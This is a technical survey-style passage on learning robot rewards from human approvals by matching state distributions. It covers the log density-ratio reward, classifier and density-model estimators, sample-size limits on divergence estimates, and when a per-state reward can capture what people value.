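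If the approved set stays fixed at these first successes, the policy matches them by pulling the second lever 50.5% of the time and improves no further. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. If new successes replace the old after each round of matching, the odds in favour of the second lever grow by about 2% per round, and the policy chooses this better lever 99% of the time after 230 rounds.

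The related method is success conditioning, in which a policy copies the actions from its successful attempts. Russo proves that copying them exactly never lowers the success rate. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeating this step leads to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes takes. They also assume a positive chance of success in every state. They delete states where the chance is zero and end the attempt when the policy reaches one, so the policy never learns to recover from them. This is the same difficulty as the reward of minus infinity. Both proofs concern copying actions, so neither guarantees that a policy trained on the log-ratio reward will keep improving.

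Luck is one reason the guarantee may not carry over. Russo warns that the states in successful attempts can differ from the states a policy reaches by copying their actions, because successful attempts also contain lucky breaks. Suppose the cup slips in half of all grasps, whatever the robot does, and every slip leads to rejection. The approved set then contains no slips, and no policy that grasps the cup can match it. The penalty for slipping counts against grasping, even though every approved attempt required a grasp. The states in successful attempts and the states reached by copying their actions are the same if the same action always has the same result.

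Replacing the approved set each round is expensive, since people have to judge every new batch. Suppose the approvals come instead from an older policy with state distribution $d_\beta$. The ratio then has a second factor:

$$\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)} = \frac{P_\beta(\text{approved} \mid s)}{P_\beta(\text{approved})} \times \frac{d_\beta(s)}{d_\pi(s)}$$

The second factor pulls the policy back towards the places where the older policy spent its time. For example, a better route to the shelf might account for 1% of the old policy's time and 3% of the old approved steps, which means attempts on this route were three times as likely as average to succeed. If the current policy spends 6% of its time there, each step on the route gets a reward of ln(0.03/0.06) ≈ −0.69. The reward discourages this promising route because the old policy seldom took it.

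We can drop the second factor by also keeping the old rejected attempts and estimating the chance of approval directly. But then the reward no longer responds to where the policy goes, which brings back the problems of a frozen reward. The estimate also reflects the old policy's skill at finishing the task, so a state may get a low estimate only because the old policy used to drop the cup afterwards.

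Russo takes a more favourable view of old data in success conditioning. Generating and judging attempts often costs far more than extra training, and old successes are the right samples for imitating the old policy at its best. The same is true of the log-ratio reward with a fixed approved set. However, as the lever example shows, the policy stops improving once it has matched that set.

### Ratings and comparisons

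Russo gives a way of using graded ratings that preserves the original goal. Rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and treat each one as the probability that the attempt counts as a success. The identity then becomes

$$\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)} = \frac{\text{average rating of steps in } s}{\text{average rating of all steps}}$$

In practice, the method stores every attempt and weights its states by the attempt's rating. This can work before any attempt succeeds. If none of the 100 attempts reached the shelf, but the person gave 0.25 to the 30 that lifted the cup and 0 to the others, the average rating is 0.075. Carrying the cup then has a ratio of 0.25/0.075, or about 3.3, and a reward of 1.20 per step.

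The reward depends on which rating counts as zero. Suppose the person used a scale from 1 to 5, gave the lifting attempts a 2 and the others a 1, and nobody rescaled the numbers. The average would be 1.3, and carrying the cup would earn only 0.43. The useless attempts would also stay in the approved set, with half the weight of the better ones.

Another option is to approve every attempt that scores above some threshold. Russo tests this on a simulated choice between 100 options. One reliably scores around 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but usually score near 0 or near 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30%, so the threshold separates them more sharply than their average scores do. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option passes only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one about 6%. A person who approves only the highest-scoring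 attempts may therefore teach a robot to prefer volatile behavior to reliable behavior.

Comparisons can also define an approved set, made up of the preferred attempt from each pair. In random pairs from the current policy, half of the attempts win, so the ratio never exceeds 2 and the reward never exceeds 0.69. The winner of a pair may still be a failure, but it gets the same weight as a real success.

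### Confidence scores for part of the data

*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) already used the identity for a slightly different purpose, learning from a mixture of good and bad demonstrations. It assumes that someone gives some of the state-action pairs a confidence score $r$, the probability that the pair came from the best demonstrator. Weighting each pair by $r/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average score, turns the mixture into the best demonstrator's distribution. With $\alpha = 1/3$, a pair scored 0.9 counts 2.7 times and one scored 0.1 counts 0.3 times.

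They proposed two methods for the case where most pairs have no score:

- 2IWIL trains a classifier on all the data to predict the missing scores. It then applies the weights in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a standard method that rewards a policy for behaviour that a second network cannot tell from the expert's.
- IC-GAIL does without predicted scores. It blends the policy's behaviour with the bad part of the demonstrations, in the proportions $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$, and trains the policy until the blend matches the demonstrations as a whole. The bad part is the same on both sides, so the two can match only if the policy behaves like the best demonstrator.

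Wu and colleagues tested both methods, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, on five simulated robots, with five training runs for each experiment. One optimal policy and two half-trained ones supplied equal numbers of pairs, and 20% of the pairs had scores. The data sets were small, from 20 pairs for a hopping robot to 2,500 for a running one. Both methods beat ordinary GAIL by a large margin, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four of the robots, though it learned more slowly than 2IWIL. Random errors in the scores made little difference on the one robot where the researchers tried them.

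These results are weaker evidence about human verdicts than they seem, because the scores came from a classifier trained on the demonstration data, and the random noise added to them is a mild substitute for a person's mistakes. The method also needs scores for individual state-action pairs, which people find hard to give. Each pair's score could instead be the average of the verdicts on whole attempts that contain it, but the experiments did not test this.

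Later researchers looked for ways to avoid collecting the scores. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) learns the scores together with the policy, using a separate measure of how good the resulting policy is. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) describes WGAIL, which calculates the weights from the policy and GAIL's second network. The 2023 paper's experiments had no confidence scores for 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, so they used each demonstrator's normalised reward instead.

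### Judging states instead of attempts

A success classifier is a network that estimates the probability that a state is a success, and the logarithm of that probability can serve as a reward. If the classifier learned from verdicts on whole attempts by the current policy, this reward would be $\log P(\text{approved} \mid s)$, which differs from the log-ratio reward only by a constant. But most success classifiers learn from labels for single states, so they estimate whether a state shows a success rather than whether it belongs to an approved attempt. A picture of the cup in mid-air is labeled "no" because it does not show a success, even though 40% of the steps in which the robot carried the cup belonged to approved attempts.

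Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced VICE in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. It needs only examples of the desired outcome, such as images of an object at its goal. VICE trains a classifier to separate these examples from the states that the policy currently visits, and retrains it as the policy changes. If the classifier is instead trained only once, on the examples and the states of a random policy, the policy can find states unlike anything in the training data that the classifier mistakes for successes.

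The table gives the final distance from the goal in three simulated tasks, averaged over five trials, for the version of VICE whose objective is success at every step. The last column is for a policy that received a reward of 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Example states | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
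| Four-legged robot walking to a spot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE did better than the true signal in the two harder tasks, even though it had less information about success. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the smoother reward, which gives the policy some guidance before it reaches the goal. Results varied widely between trials for the maze and the four-legged robot, so the pushing task is the strongest evidence.

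Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced the burden of providing ten thousand examples by having a real robot occasionally show a person an image and ask whether it was a success. A run needed 25 to 75 of these questions and one to four hours of practice. The robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over an object and put a book on a shelf from camera images.

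Singh and colleagues asked people about the image that the classifier rated most likely to show success, because the policy is trained to reach such states and a false success does the most harm there. They found that the usual approach, asking about the images the classifier is least certain of, didn't work very well.

All of these methods need the approved states and the policy's states to be of the same kind. *Learning Behaviors from a Single Video Demonstration Using Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019) avoids this requirement by using human judgement. People watched a 0.3-second clip of a demonstration next to a clip of a simulated one-legged robot, and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict the ratings from the robot's internal state and the video, and its predictions became the reward. The ratings define which of the robot's states count as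 the demonstrator's, so the demonstrator can have a different body. In one experiment, the robot learned a backflip from a YouTube video of a human.

In another experiment, with a simulated demonstration and 350 ratings, the robot did two backflips in eight seconds. With a reward model trained on 350 comparisons, it did one. On a hand-written backflip reward, the two methods scored 3,365 and 2,064, while a policy trained directly on that reward scored 19,860. Gandhi and colleagues give one figure per method and no spread, so the result shows that the idea can work but is only weak evidence that it beats comparisons. Unlike the log-ratio reward, a similarity score depends on how close the robot comes to one demonstration, and it doesn't fall when the robot spends too much of its time in the same pose.

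## How is the ratio between the two distributions estimated?

In the examples so far, the share of time spent in each state was known. In practice, the only data are a list of states from approved attempts and a list of states from the policy's recent attempts. Every method of estimating the ratio from these lists assumes something about the states that appear in neither.

### Counts and bell curves

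Counting works if there are few states. If $n_E(s)$ of the $N_E$ approved steps are in state $s$, and $n_\pi(s)$ of the policy's $N_\pi$ steps are, then

$$\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)} \approx \log\frac{n_E(s)}{N_E} - \log\frac{n_\pi(s)}{N_\pi}$$

With discounting, a step at time $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ instead of 1. The method requires no assumptions about the shape of either distribution, but the number of possible states grows quickly. If each joint angle of a seven-joint robot arm is sorted into ten bins, the arm has ten million possible states. The 4,000 approved states from the cup example would cover at most 0.04% of them.

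A fitted Gaussian, or bell curve, needs far less data. For seven joint angles it has 35 numbers to estimate (seven averages and 28 variances and covariances). The KL divergence between two Gaussians also has an exact formula, which in one dimension is

$$D(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) = \log\frac{\sigma_E}{\sigma_\pi} + \frac{\sigma_\pi^2 + (\mu_\pi-\mu_E)^2}{2\sigma_E^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method from 2016 that computed the log ratio exactly in this way. It had to assume that the expert's distribution was Gaussian and that the physics was roughly linear.

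The Gaussian assumption fails when people approve of two different behaviours. Suppose half of the approved states cluster around −1 and half around +1, perhaps because the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single Gaussian fitted to these states has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its peak is at 0, where there are no approved states.

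| Policy | KL using the fitted Gaussian | True KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads out like the fitted Gaussian | 0 | 18.2 |
| Always passes on the right, near +1 | 2.31 | 0.69 |

The estimate ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The first policy spends about 70% of its time outside both clusters, yet its reward is zero everywhere, as if it had matched the expert. A mixture of two Gaussians would solve this example, but someone would have to know to look for two clusters.

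### A classifier

Most current methods estimate the ratio without estimating either density. A neural network takes in a state and outputs $D(s)$, the probability that the state came from the approved set and not from the policy's batch. With both lists weighted equally, training minimises

$$-\sum_s \big[d_E(s)\log D(s) + d_\pi(s)\log(1-D(s))\big]$$

For each state, this is lowest where $d_E/D = d_\pi/(1-D)$, so the best possible classifier satisfies

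$$\log\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)} = \log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}$$

The left side is the logit, the number a classifier computes before converting it to a probability. An output of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, 0.9 gives 2.20 (log 9), and 0.999999 gives 13.8.

The second network in GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, is a classifier of this kind. Researchers call the approach adversarial imitation because the classifier and the policy train against each other. Chirra and colleagues explain that GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL can all use the same classifier and differ only in how they convert the logit $\ell$ into a reward. GAIL uses the Jensen-Shannon reward, $\log(1+e^\ell)$.

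A classifier can be trained from samples alone and works for distributions of any shape. But its training loss barely changes where the reward changes most. For an approved state, raising the output from 0.99 to 0.999999 reduces the loss by only 0.01 but triples the reward from 4.6 to 13.8. Small errors in a confident classifier therefore become large errors in the reward.

The classifier can also memorise its training data. In the cup example, the 4,000 approved states are also among the policy's 20,000. A network that memorised every state would give each approved state a ratio of 5, because it makes up 1/4,000 of the approved states and 1/20,000 of the policy's. It would give each rejected state a ratio of 0, because those states appear only in the policy's data. Every step of an approved attempt would then receive a reward of 1.61, and every step of a rejected one would receive minus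 infinity. These rewards copy the person's verdict onto each step, so attempt 37 would get no credit for its grasp.

Testing the classifier on whole attempts left out of its training is a sensible way to check for memorising. Leaving out only single steps would make the test too easy, because neighbouring steps of an attempt are nearly identical.

### Density models

Another approach is to model the densities directly. *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues, 2021) fits a density model to the expert's state-action pairs once, before any reinforcement learning. The policy then receives the model's log density as a fixed reward, plus a bonus for spreading out that replaces $-\log d_\pi$. The bonus comes from a lower bound on the entropy of the policy's distribution. This avoids training the policy against a classifier, but the bound is loose, and for robots it assumes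 that physics is deterministic and that different actions always lead to different states.

The experiments used two kinds of density model. An autoregressive model predicts each coordinate of a state from the ones before it. An energy-based model gives each state a number that equals its log density up to an unknown constant. The table shows the average scores on two simulated robots after a single demonstration.

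| Robot | GAIL | Autoregressive model | Energy-based model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 2,299 | 555 | 4,293 | 4,362 |
| Humanoid | 204 | 6,088 | 5,305 | 5,417 |

The autoregressive model failed on the Ant because its density estimate had false peaks in regions the expert never visited, and the policy settled on them. A density model has to be accurate everywhere the policy might go, but its training data come only from the expert.

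Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023), in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*, ran into the same difficulty when they modelled both densities. They used normalising flows, networks that transform data reversibly into a simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian. If $f$ is the transformation and $p_Z$ the simple density, then in one dimension

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log |f'(x)|$$

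The second term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the data. Freund and colleagues first trained one flow on the expert's data and another on the policy's, and used the difference between their log densities as the reward. On a scale where the expert scores 1, the resulting policies averaged 0.16 across five simulated robots. Each flow had to evaluate states from the other's data, which were unlike its own training data.

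They then trained the two flows together, using a formula for the KL divergence due to Donsker and Varadhan:

$$D(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) = \sup_x \; \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[x(s)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[e^{x(s)}\big]$$

The best function $x$ is the log of $d_\pi/d_E$ plus any constant, so $-x$ can serve as the reward. Freund and colleagues set $x$ to the difference between the two flows' log densities and trained both flows to maximise the expression. The average score rose to 1.01. The method also reached expert level when it compared only states, not actions. But when trained together, the flows are more like a classifier with an unusual structure than two density models, because only the difference between their log densities has to be right.

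The two studies got different results when they used the expert's log density on its own. Freund and colleagues got a score of about zero with that reward. When Kim and colleagues removed the part of their bonus that rewards varied states, leaving only the usual bonus for random actions, scores stayed at or above expert level on most robots. A simulated running robot scored 5,658 to the expert's 4,142 because it concentrated on the expert's most common behaviour, which made it a worse imitation. The results may differ because the studies used different density models, but Freund and colleagues could not run the earlier method because its code was not available.

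Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, used flows to model how the expert moves from one state to the next. With few demonstrations the flow overfitted, so they added random noise to the states and reduced it during training. They also stopped any log density from falling below −15. This extra modelling gave them an estimate of the KL divergence, which they used to choose the best policy without knowing the true reward. In this setting their method matched or beat three others in most comparisons, though each result came from only three training runs. Such an estimate would be useful with human verdicts, where there is no true reward to check against.

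### Ratios from stored data

The estimators above need new attempts whenever the policy changes. SMODICE, which Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, works entirely from stored attempts. If $d_O$ is the distribution of the stored data, then

$$D(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) = \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{d_O(s)}{d_E(s)}\Big] + D(d_\pi \,\|\, d_O)$$

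The first term is a fixed reward of $\log d_E(s) - \log d_O(s)$, which a classifier can estimate once from the two sets of stored data. The second is a penalty for leaving the stored data, and it cancels the unwanted bonus in the fixed reward. SMODICE applies the penalty to state-action pairs instead of states. The resulting penalty is at least as large, so the method minimises an upper bound on the KL divergence.

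The rest is ordinary regression. SMODICE fits a value function to the stored data, uses it to calculate how much more often the best policy would take each stored action, and trains the policy to copy the stored actions with those weights. (The paper's formula for the ideal classifier has the two distributions the wrong way round, and anyone who followed it literally would reverse the sign of the reward.)

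The theory requires the stored data to include every state the expert visits. With human verdicts, storing the approved attempts along with the rejected ones meets this condition. But the policy can only recombine actions that some earlier policy tried, so SMODICE can't discover a good way of placing the cup if no stored attempt contains one.

### When the distributions don't overlap

Suppose every approved attempt leaves the cup at one exact point and the policy always leaves it at another. The reverse KL is infinite and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2, whether the points are a centimetre or a metre apart. A classifier can separate the two distributions perfectly, so its logits for the policy's states keep falling as training continues. Differences between those logits come from the shape of the network and give little information about which way to move the cup.

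| Distance between the points | Reverse KL | Reverse KL with noise | Squared MMD | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | ∞ | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 cm |
| 10 cm | ∞ | 0.5 | 0.79 | 10 cm |
| 1 m | ∞ | 50 | 2.00 | 1 m |
| 2 m | ∞ | 200 | 2.00 | 2 m |

This problem is milder than in ordinary imitation when the approvals are fresh, because every approved state then comes from the policy's own attempts. The ratio at those states therefore cannot exceed $1/P(\text{approved})$. The problem remains for older approvals, human demonstrations, and states that appear only in rejected attempts.

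Adding random noise to both sets of states makes them overlap. With noise that has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the KL divergence falls steadily as the cup gets closer (third column of the table). Another common remedy is to limit the size of the reward. Freund and colleagues used a function to keep their log ratio between −6 and 6, and without this limit the average score fell from 1.01 to −0.09. A limit prevents extreme values, but it doesn't help the policy tell which way to move if the original reward gave no indication.

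The last two columns show distances that take account of how far apart the states are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures similarity with a kernel $k(s,s')$, as the method of Wang and colleagues does. The kernel is typically 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The matching reward is

$$r(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim d_E}\,[k(s,s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim d_\pi}\,[k(s,s')]$$

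or how similar $s$ is to the approved states on average, minus how similar it is to the policy's own. No network is necessary and the reward is always finite. In the table the kernel has a width of 10 cm, and MMD is no more use than the KL beyond about a metre.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It gives a useful direction for bringing the two distributions closer, however far apart they are.

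The Wasserstein distance and MMD can both fail to rank approved behaviour above unapproved behaviour. In the earlier example with clusters at −1 and +1, a policy that always goes to +1 does something people approved of, and one that always goes to 0 does something nobody approved of. The Wasserstein distance to the approved set is about 1 for both, because the first policy needs half of its probability moved by 2 and the second needs all of it moved by 1. The reverse KL, by contrast, is much lower for the first. With MMD, the ranking depends on the kernel. With a width of 0.5, the squared distance is 0.50 for the first policy and 1.23 for the second, but with a width of 2 it is 0.20 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

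They also need a sensible measure of similarity between states. Two camera images may differ in only a few pixels even though the cup is on the shelf in one and falling in the other. Neither reward can be interpreted as simply as the log ratio, which can be read as the factor by which a state raises the chance of approval.

### How large a divergence can samples prove?

The number of samples limits even a perfect estimator. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers any procedure that takes $N$ independent samples from a distribution $Q$ and returns a lower bound on $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever $P$ and $Q$ are. It proves that, with probability at least $1-4\delta$, this bound is no greater than $\ln N$, even if the procedure knows $P$ exactly.

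The proof uses a second distribution that draws from $P$ with probability $1/N$ and from $Q$ otherwise. Its divergence from $P$ is at most $\ln N$. With a probability of at least one in four, $N$ samples from it include no draw from $P$ and look exactly like samples from $Q$. A procedure that returned a value above $\ln N$ for $Q$ would therefore too often return it for the second distribution as well, where it would be wrong.

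For the reverse KL, $Q$ is the expert's distribution, so $N$ is the number of approved states. With the 4,000 states from the cup example, the largest divergence we could prove is 8.3. The limit is probably lower, because steps from the same attempt are not independent. If each of the 20 approved attempts counted as one sample, it would be 3.0. Proving the divergence of 50 in the table above would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for when both distributions are known only from samples, and uses it to argue for a Wasserstein measure instead.

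The theorem concerns the average over all states, but similar reasoning applies to a single reward. If a state doesn't appear among 4,000 approved ones, the expert may never visit it or may visit it one time in 4,000. A logit of −13.8 corresponds to an estimate that the state is a million times rarer under the expert than under the policy. The data can't support such a precise estimate, so the precision must come from the network's assumptions, which is a good reason to set a minimum reward.

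The limit applies only to guaranteed lower bounds that assume nothing about the distributions. McAllester and Stratos point out that estimators without a guarantee may still work well. Training a policy also requires knowing only which states are better, which is easier to establish than the exact size of the divergence.

### Making better use of a rough ratio

Recent work keeps the rough estimate of the ratio but changes how the reward uses it. For example, Chirra and colleagues used automated search to find a new reward function. In the game used for the search, most log ratios lay between −1 and 0, and values near −2 came from nearly random behaviour. At a log ratio of −2, GAIL's reward is 0.13, still 18% of its value at a log ratio of 0. The discovered function gives 0.002 at −2, less than 1% of its own value at 0. In that game, it reduced the Wasserstein distance to the expert by 20%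 and raised the score by 12.5% compared with GAIL.

How the researchers restrained the classifier mattered at least as much. They tried five settings on three simplified Atari games, including the game used for the search. GAIL's average score ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 of the expert's, and the discovered function's from 0.61 to 0.96. The discovered function was better in three of the five settings, so its advantage depends partly on how the classifier is restrained.

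Diwan and colleagues instead build up the reward over many rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. A classifier estimates the log ratio $\ell$ for the current policy.
2. The new reward is a weighted average of the old reward and the estimate, $(1-\epsilon)\,r + \epsilon\beta\,\ell$, where $\beta$ sets the importance of matching the expert.
3. The policy improves on this reward but has to stay close to its previous version.
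4. The method recalculates the reward with a smaller weight, $\epsilon/(1+\eta)$, where $\eta$ measures how strongly the limit in step 3 held the policy back.

The new policy is provably the best possible one for the corrected reward, given a bonus for random actions. If the ratios are exact, each round also provably brings the policy closer to the expert. On eight simulated robot tasks, with 20 training runs each, the method's combined score was 2.4 times that of competing methods.

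The final reward also remains useful, unlike the ordinary log-ratio reward, which vanishes once the policy matches the expert. The bonus for random actions keeps the policy slightly away from an exact match, and $\beta$ magnifies the small log ratios that remain. A new policy for the Ant robot, trained from scratch on the finished reward, reached 0.63 of the expert's score, against 0.10 with the reward from AIRL. However, AIRL imitated the expert better on a hopping robot (0.68 against 0.49).

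Diwan and colleagues say that adversarial methods typically fail when the classifier becomes perfect, whereas theirs always benefits from a more accurate one. Their method does benefit as long as the true ratio is finite, but where the distributions don't overlap, a more accurate classifier only produces more extreme logits. Diwan and colleagues also acknowledge that errors in the estimated ratio weaken their guarantees in practice.

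## What must hold for the reward to track what people want?

Even if the density ratio were exact and the policy's state distribution matched that of the approved attempts, whether people liked the result would depend on several assumptions about the task, the recorded data, the approvals and the robot. Each assumption can fail in an example small enough to work through by hand.

### An attempt is as good as the sum of its states

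The basic assumption is that people value each state at some number $r(s)$, and that the quality of an attempt is the discounted sum of these values. Nobody has to write the values down. If they all lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the KL divergence limits how far the policy's expected return $J_\pi$ can be from the expert's, $J_E$.

Expected return is an average over the state distribution, so

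$$|J_E - J_\pi| = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big|\sum_s \big(d_E(s)-d_\pi(s)\big)\,r(s)\Big| \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(d_\pi, d_E)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of $|d_E(s)-d_\pi(s)|$ over all states. It is the share of time that the policy would have to move from some states to others to match the expert. Pinsker's inequality, in the form that *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses, states that TV is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence. Together these give

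$$|J_E - J_\pi| \le \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2D}$$

To prove Pinsker's inequality, we split the states into two groups, those where the policy spends more time than the expert and all the others. If the policy spends a fraction $p$ of its time in the first group and the expert spends a fraction $q$, then TV is $p-q$. Merging states never raises the KL divergence, so we only need to show that the divergence between the two groups is at least $2(p-q)^2$. Both this divergence and $2(p-q)^2$ are zero at $p=q$. As $p$ rises from $q$, the divergence has slope $\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This is at least $4(p-q)$, the slope of $2(p-q)^2$, because the slope of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is never less than 4.

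*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves the same bound for state-action pairs and for both directions of KL. The bound holds for every set of values within the limits, including whatever set people have in mind.

The guarantee is weak, however. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and a KL divergence of 0.02, the gap can be as large as 20, where returns range from −100 to 100. If the values run from 0 to 1 instead, a lemma in *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) halves the bound, to 10 out of a possible 100. A policy can come very close to the limit of 20 in the first case. If the expert splits its time equally between a state worth +1 and a state worth −1, and the policy spends 40% of its time in the first and 60% in the second, the KL divergence is 0.0201 and the policy's return is 20 lower than the expert's.

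Long attempts make this worse when a brief event matters a lot. Ignoring discounting, suppose each attempt lasts 100 steps and knocking over another cup takes one of them. The expert does this in 1% of attempts and the policy in 10%. The KL divergence is only 0.0014, because the policy spends just a thousandth of its time knocking cups over. If each accident matters as much as 100 ordinary steps, $R_{\max}$ has to be 100, and the bound is 100 times larger.

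Even so, the result compares well with the bound Xu and colleagues proved for behavioural cloning, which grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With the same discount factor and a KL divergence of 0.02 between the expert's and the policy's choices of action, that bound is 4,000, even though two returns can differ by at most 200.

None of this applies if people's judgements do not add up over states. For example, a robot might lay two places at a table, with a red or a blue cup at each, and see only the place in front of it. People approve if the cups match. A sum of state values agrees with them only if red-red and blue-blue each score higher than red-blue and blue-red. But the two matching outcomes together contain one red and one blue cup at each place, and so do the two mismatched outcomes, so both pairs have the same total score and no choice of values can meet this condition.

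The log-ratio reward fails here too. In the approved attempts, each place has a red cup half of the time and a blue one the other half. A robot that picks each colour at random produces the same proportions, so the KL divergence and every reward are zero, yet people reject half of its attempts.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. They show this for several kinds of task, including those defined by a set of acceptable policies and those defined by a ranking of trajectories. The result holds even when the reward can depend on the action and next state as well as the current state. For small, fully known environments, they give efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

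Attitudes to risk can cause the same difficulty. One robot might break a single glass in every attempt, while another breaks ten glasses in one attempt out of ten. If each breakage lowers the reward by the same amount, the two have the same expected return without discounting, but a person who wants to avoid disasters would prefer the first. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when a per-step reward can express risk-sensitive tasks like this one and tasks with several objectives.

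The known fix is to add the relevant history to the state. If the robot's state includes the colour of the first cup, "red now, red before" can be worth more than "red now, blue before". For the glasses, the state needs a count of how many have broken so far.

### The recorded state contains what people judged

People judge what they see, but the density ratio depends only on the variables the system records. The bound above applies to people's values only if those values depend on the recorded variables.

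Suppose the record contains only the positions of the cup and the gripper. One policy sets the cup down gently, while another goes through the same positions at every step but presses hard enough to scratch the shelf. The two have identical state distributions, so the reward cannot favour the gentle one. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that such pairs of policies are easy to construct, so they do not count matching state distributions as imitation learning.

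The order of events can also disappear. In the next example, people want a robot to wash a cup and then dry it, but the record includes only whether the cup is at the sink or the towel. Each attempt lasts 100 steps, and $\gamma$ is 0.99.

| Behaviour | Discounted share at the sink | Discounted share at the towel |
|---|---|---|
| Approved: wash for 50 steps, then dry for 50 | 62.3% | 37.7% |
| Rejected: dry for 27 steps, then wash for 73 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

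The KL divergence between the two robots' state distributions is less than 0.00001. Discounting gives earlier steps more weight, so the distribution depends partly on the order of the steps, but the second robot offsets this by drying for less time. Without discounting, a robot that only swapped the two halves of the task would match the distribution exactly.

*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with simulated robots that learned each task from one video. Many earlier methods use optimal transport, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance, to reward a robot for matching individual frames. The paper shows that such a method can give the same reward to a robot moving clockwise around a grid and one moving counter-clockwise. A log-ratio reward on single frames has the same weakness because it also ignores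 order.

Their alternative, ORCA, estimates the probability $C_{t,j}$ that by time $t$ the robot has matched the first $j$ frames of the video in the right order:

$$C_{t,j} = \max\{C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\}$$

The factor $P_{t,j}$ is close to 1 if the robot's current view resembles frame $j$. A good match with a late frame has little effect unless the robot has already matched the earlier ones. The reward at each step is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by the current match with the last frame. The robot therefore also has to stay at the goal after reaching it.

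The main test used ten tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door. The researchers sped up most of each video by a factor of five to ten, so that its timing no longer suited the robot.

| Reward | Average return as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 |
| Optimal transport between nearby times only | 0.11 |
| Progress through frames, with a distance threshold | 0.16 |
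| ORCA | 0.50 |

The result supports rewarding whole sequences, but it does not isolate the effect of order. Dynamic time warping also matches frames in order, yet it did worst because it lets a robot wait at an intermediate stage and still collect a high reward. ORCA requires progress as well as order, but it scored 0.01 or less on two of the ten tasks. In a task that involved picking up a stick and pushing a bottle with it, an arm using ORCA without a warm-up stage pushed the bottle directly. The arm started near the stick, which already counted as a partial match. None of the methods in the comparison used a KL divergence.

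For the log-ratio reward, one remedy is to compare transitions, pairs of a state and the next state, instead of single states. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) uses such a reward and shows that it minimises a KL divergence between distributions of transitions. Moving from the towel to the sink then earns a large penalty, since no approved attempt includes it. The paper also notes that a reward on transitions cannot distinguish two actions with the same result. Such a reward would miss the difference between setting the cup down gently and pressing it down hard. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) also rewards transitions, but derives the reward from optimal transport.

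Adding actions to the state solves the problem of the scratched shelf. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time in which a policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, the policy must be $\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. A policy that matches an expert's state-action distribution therefore chooses actions with the same probabilities as the expert in every state it visits. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses this result in its survey of imitation methods.

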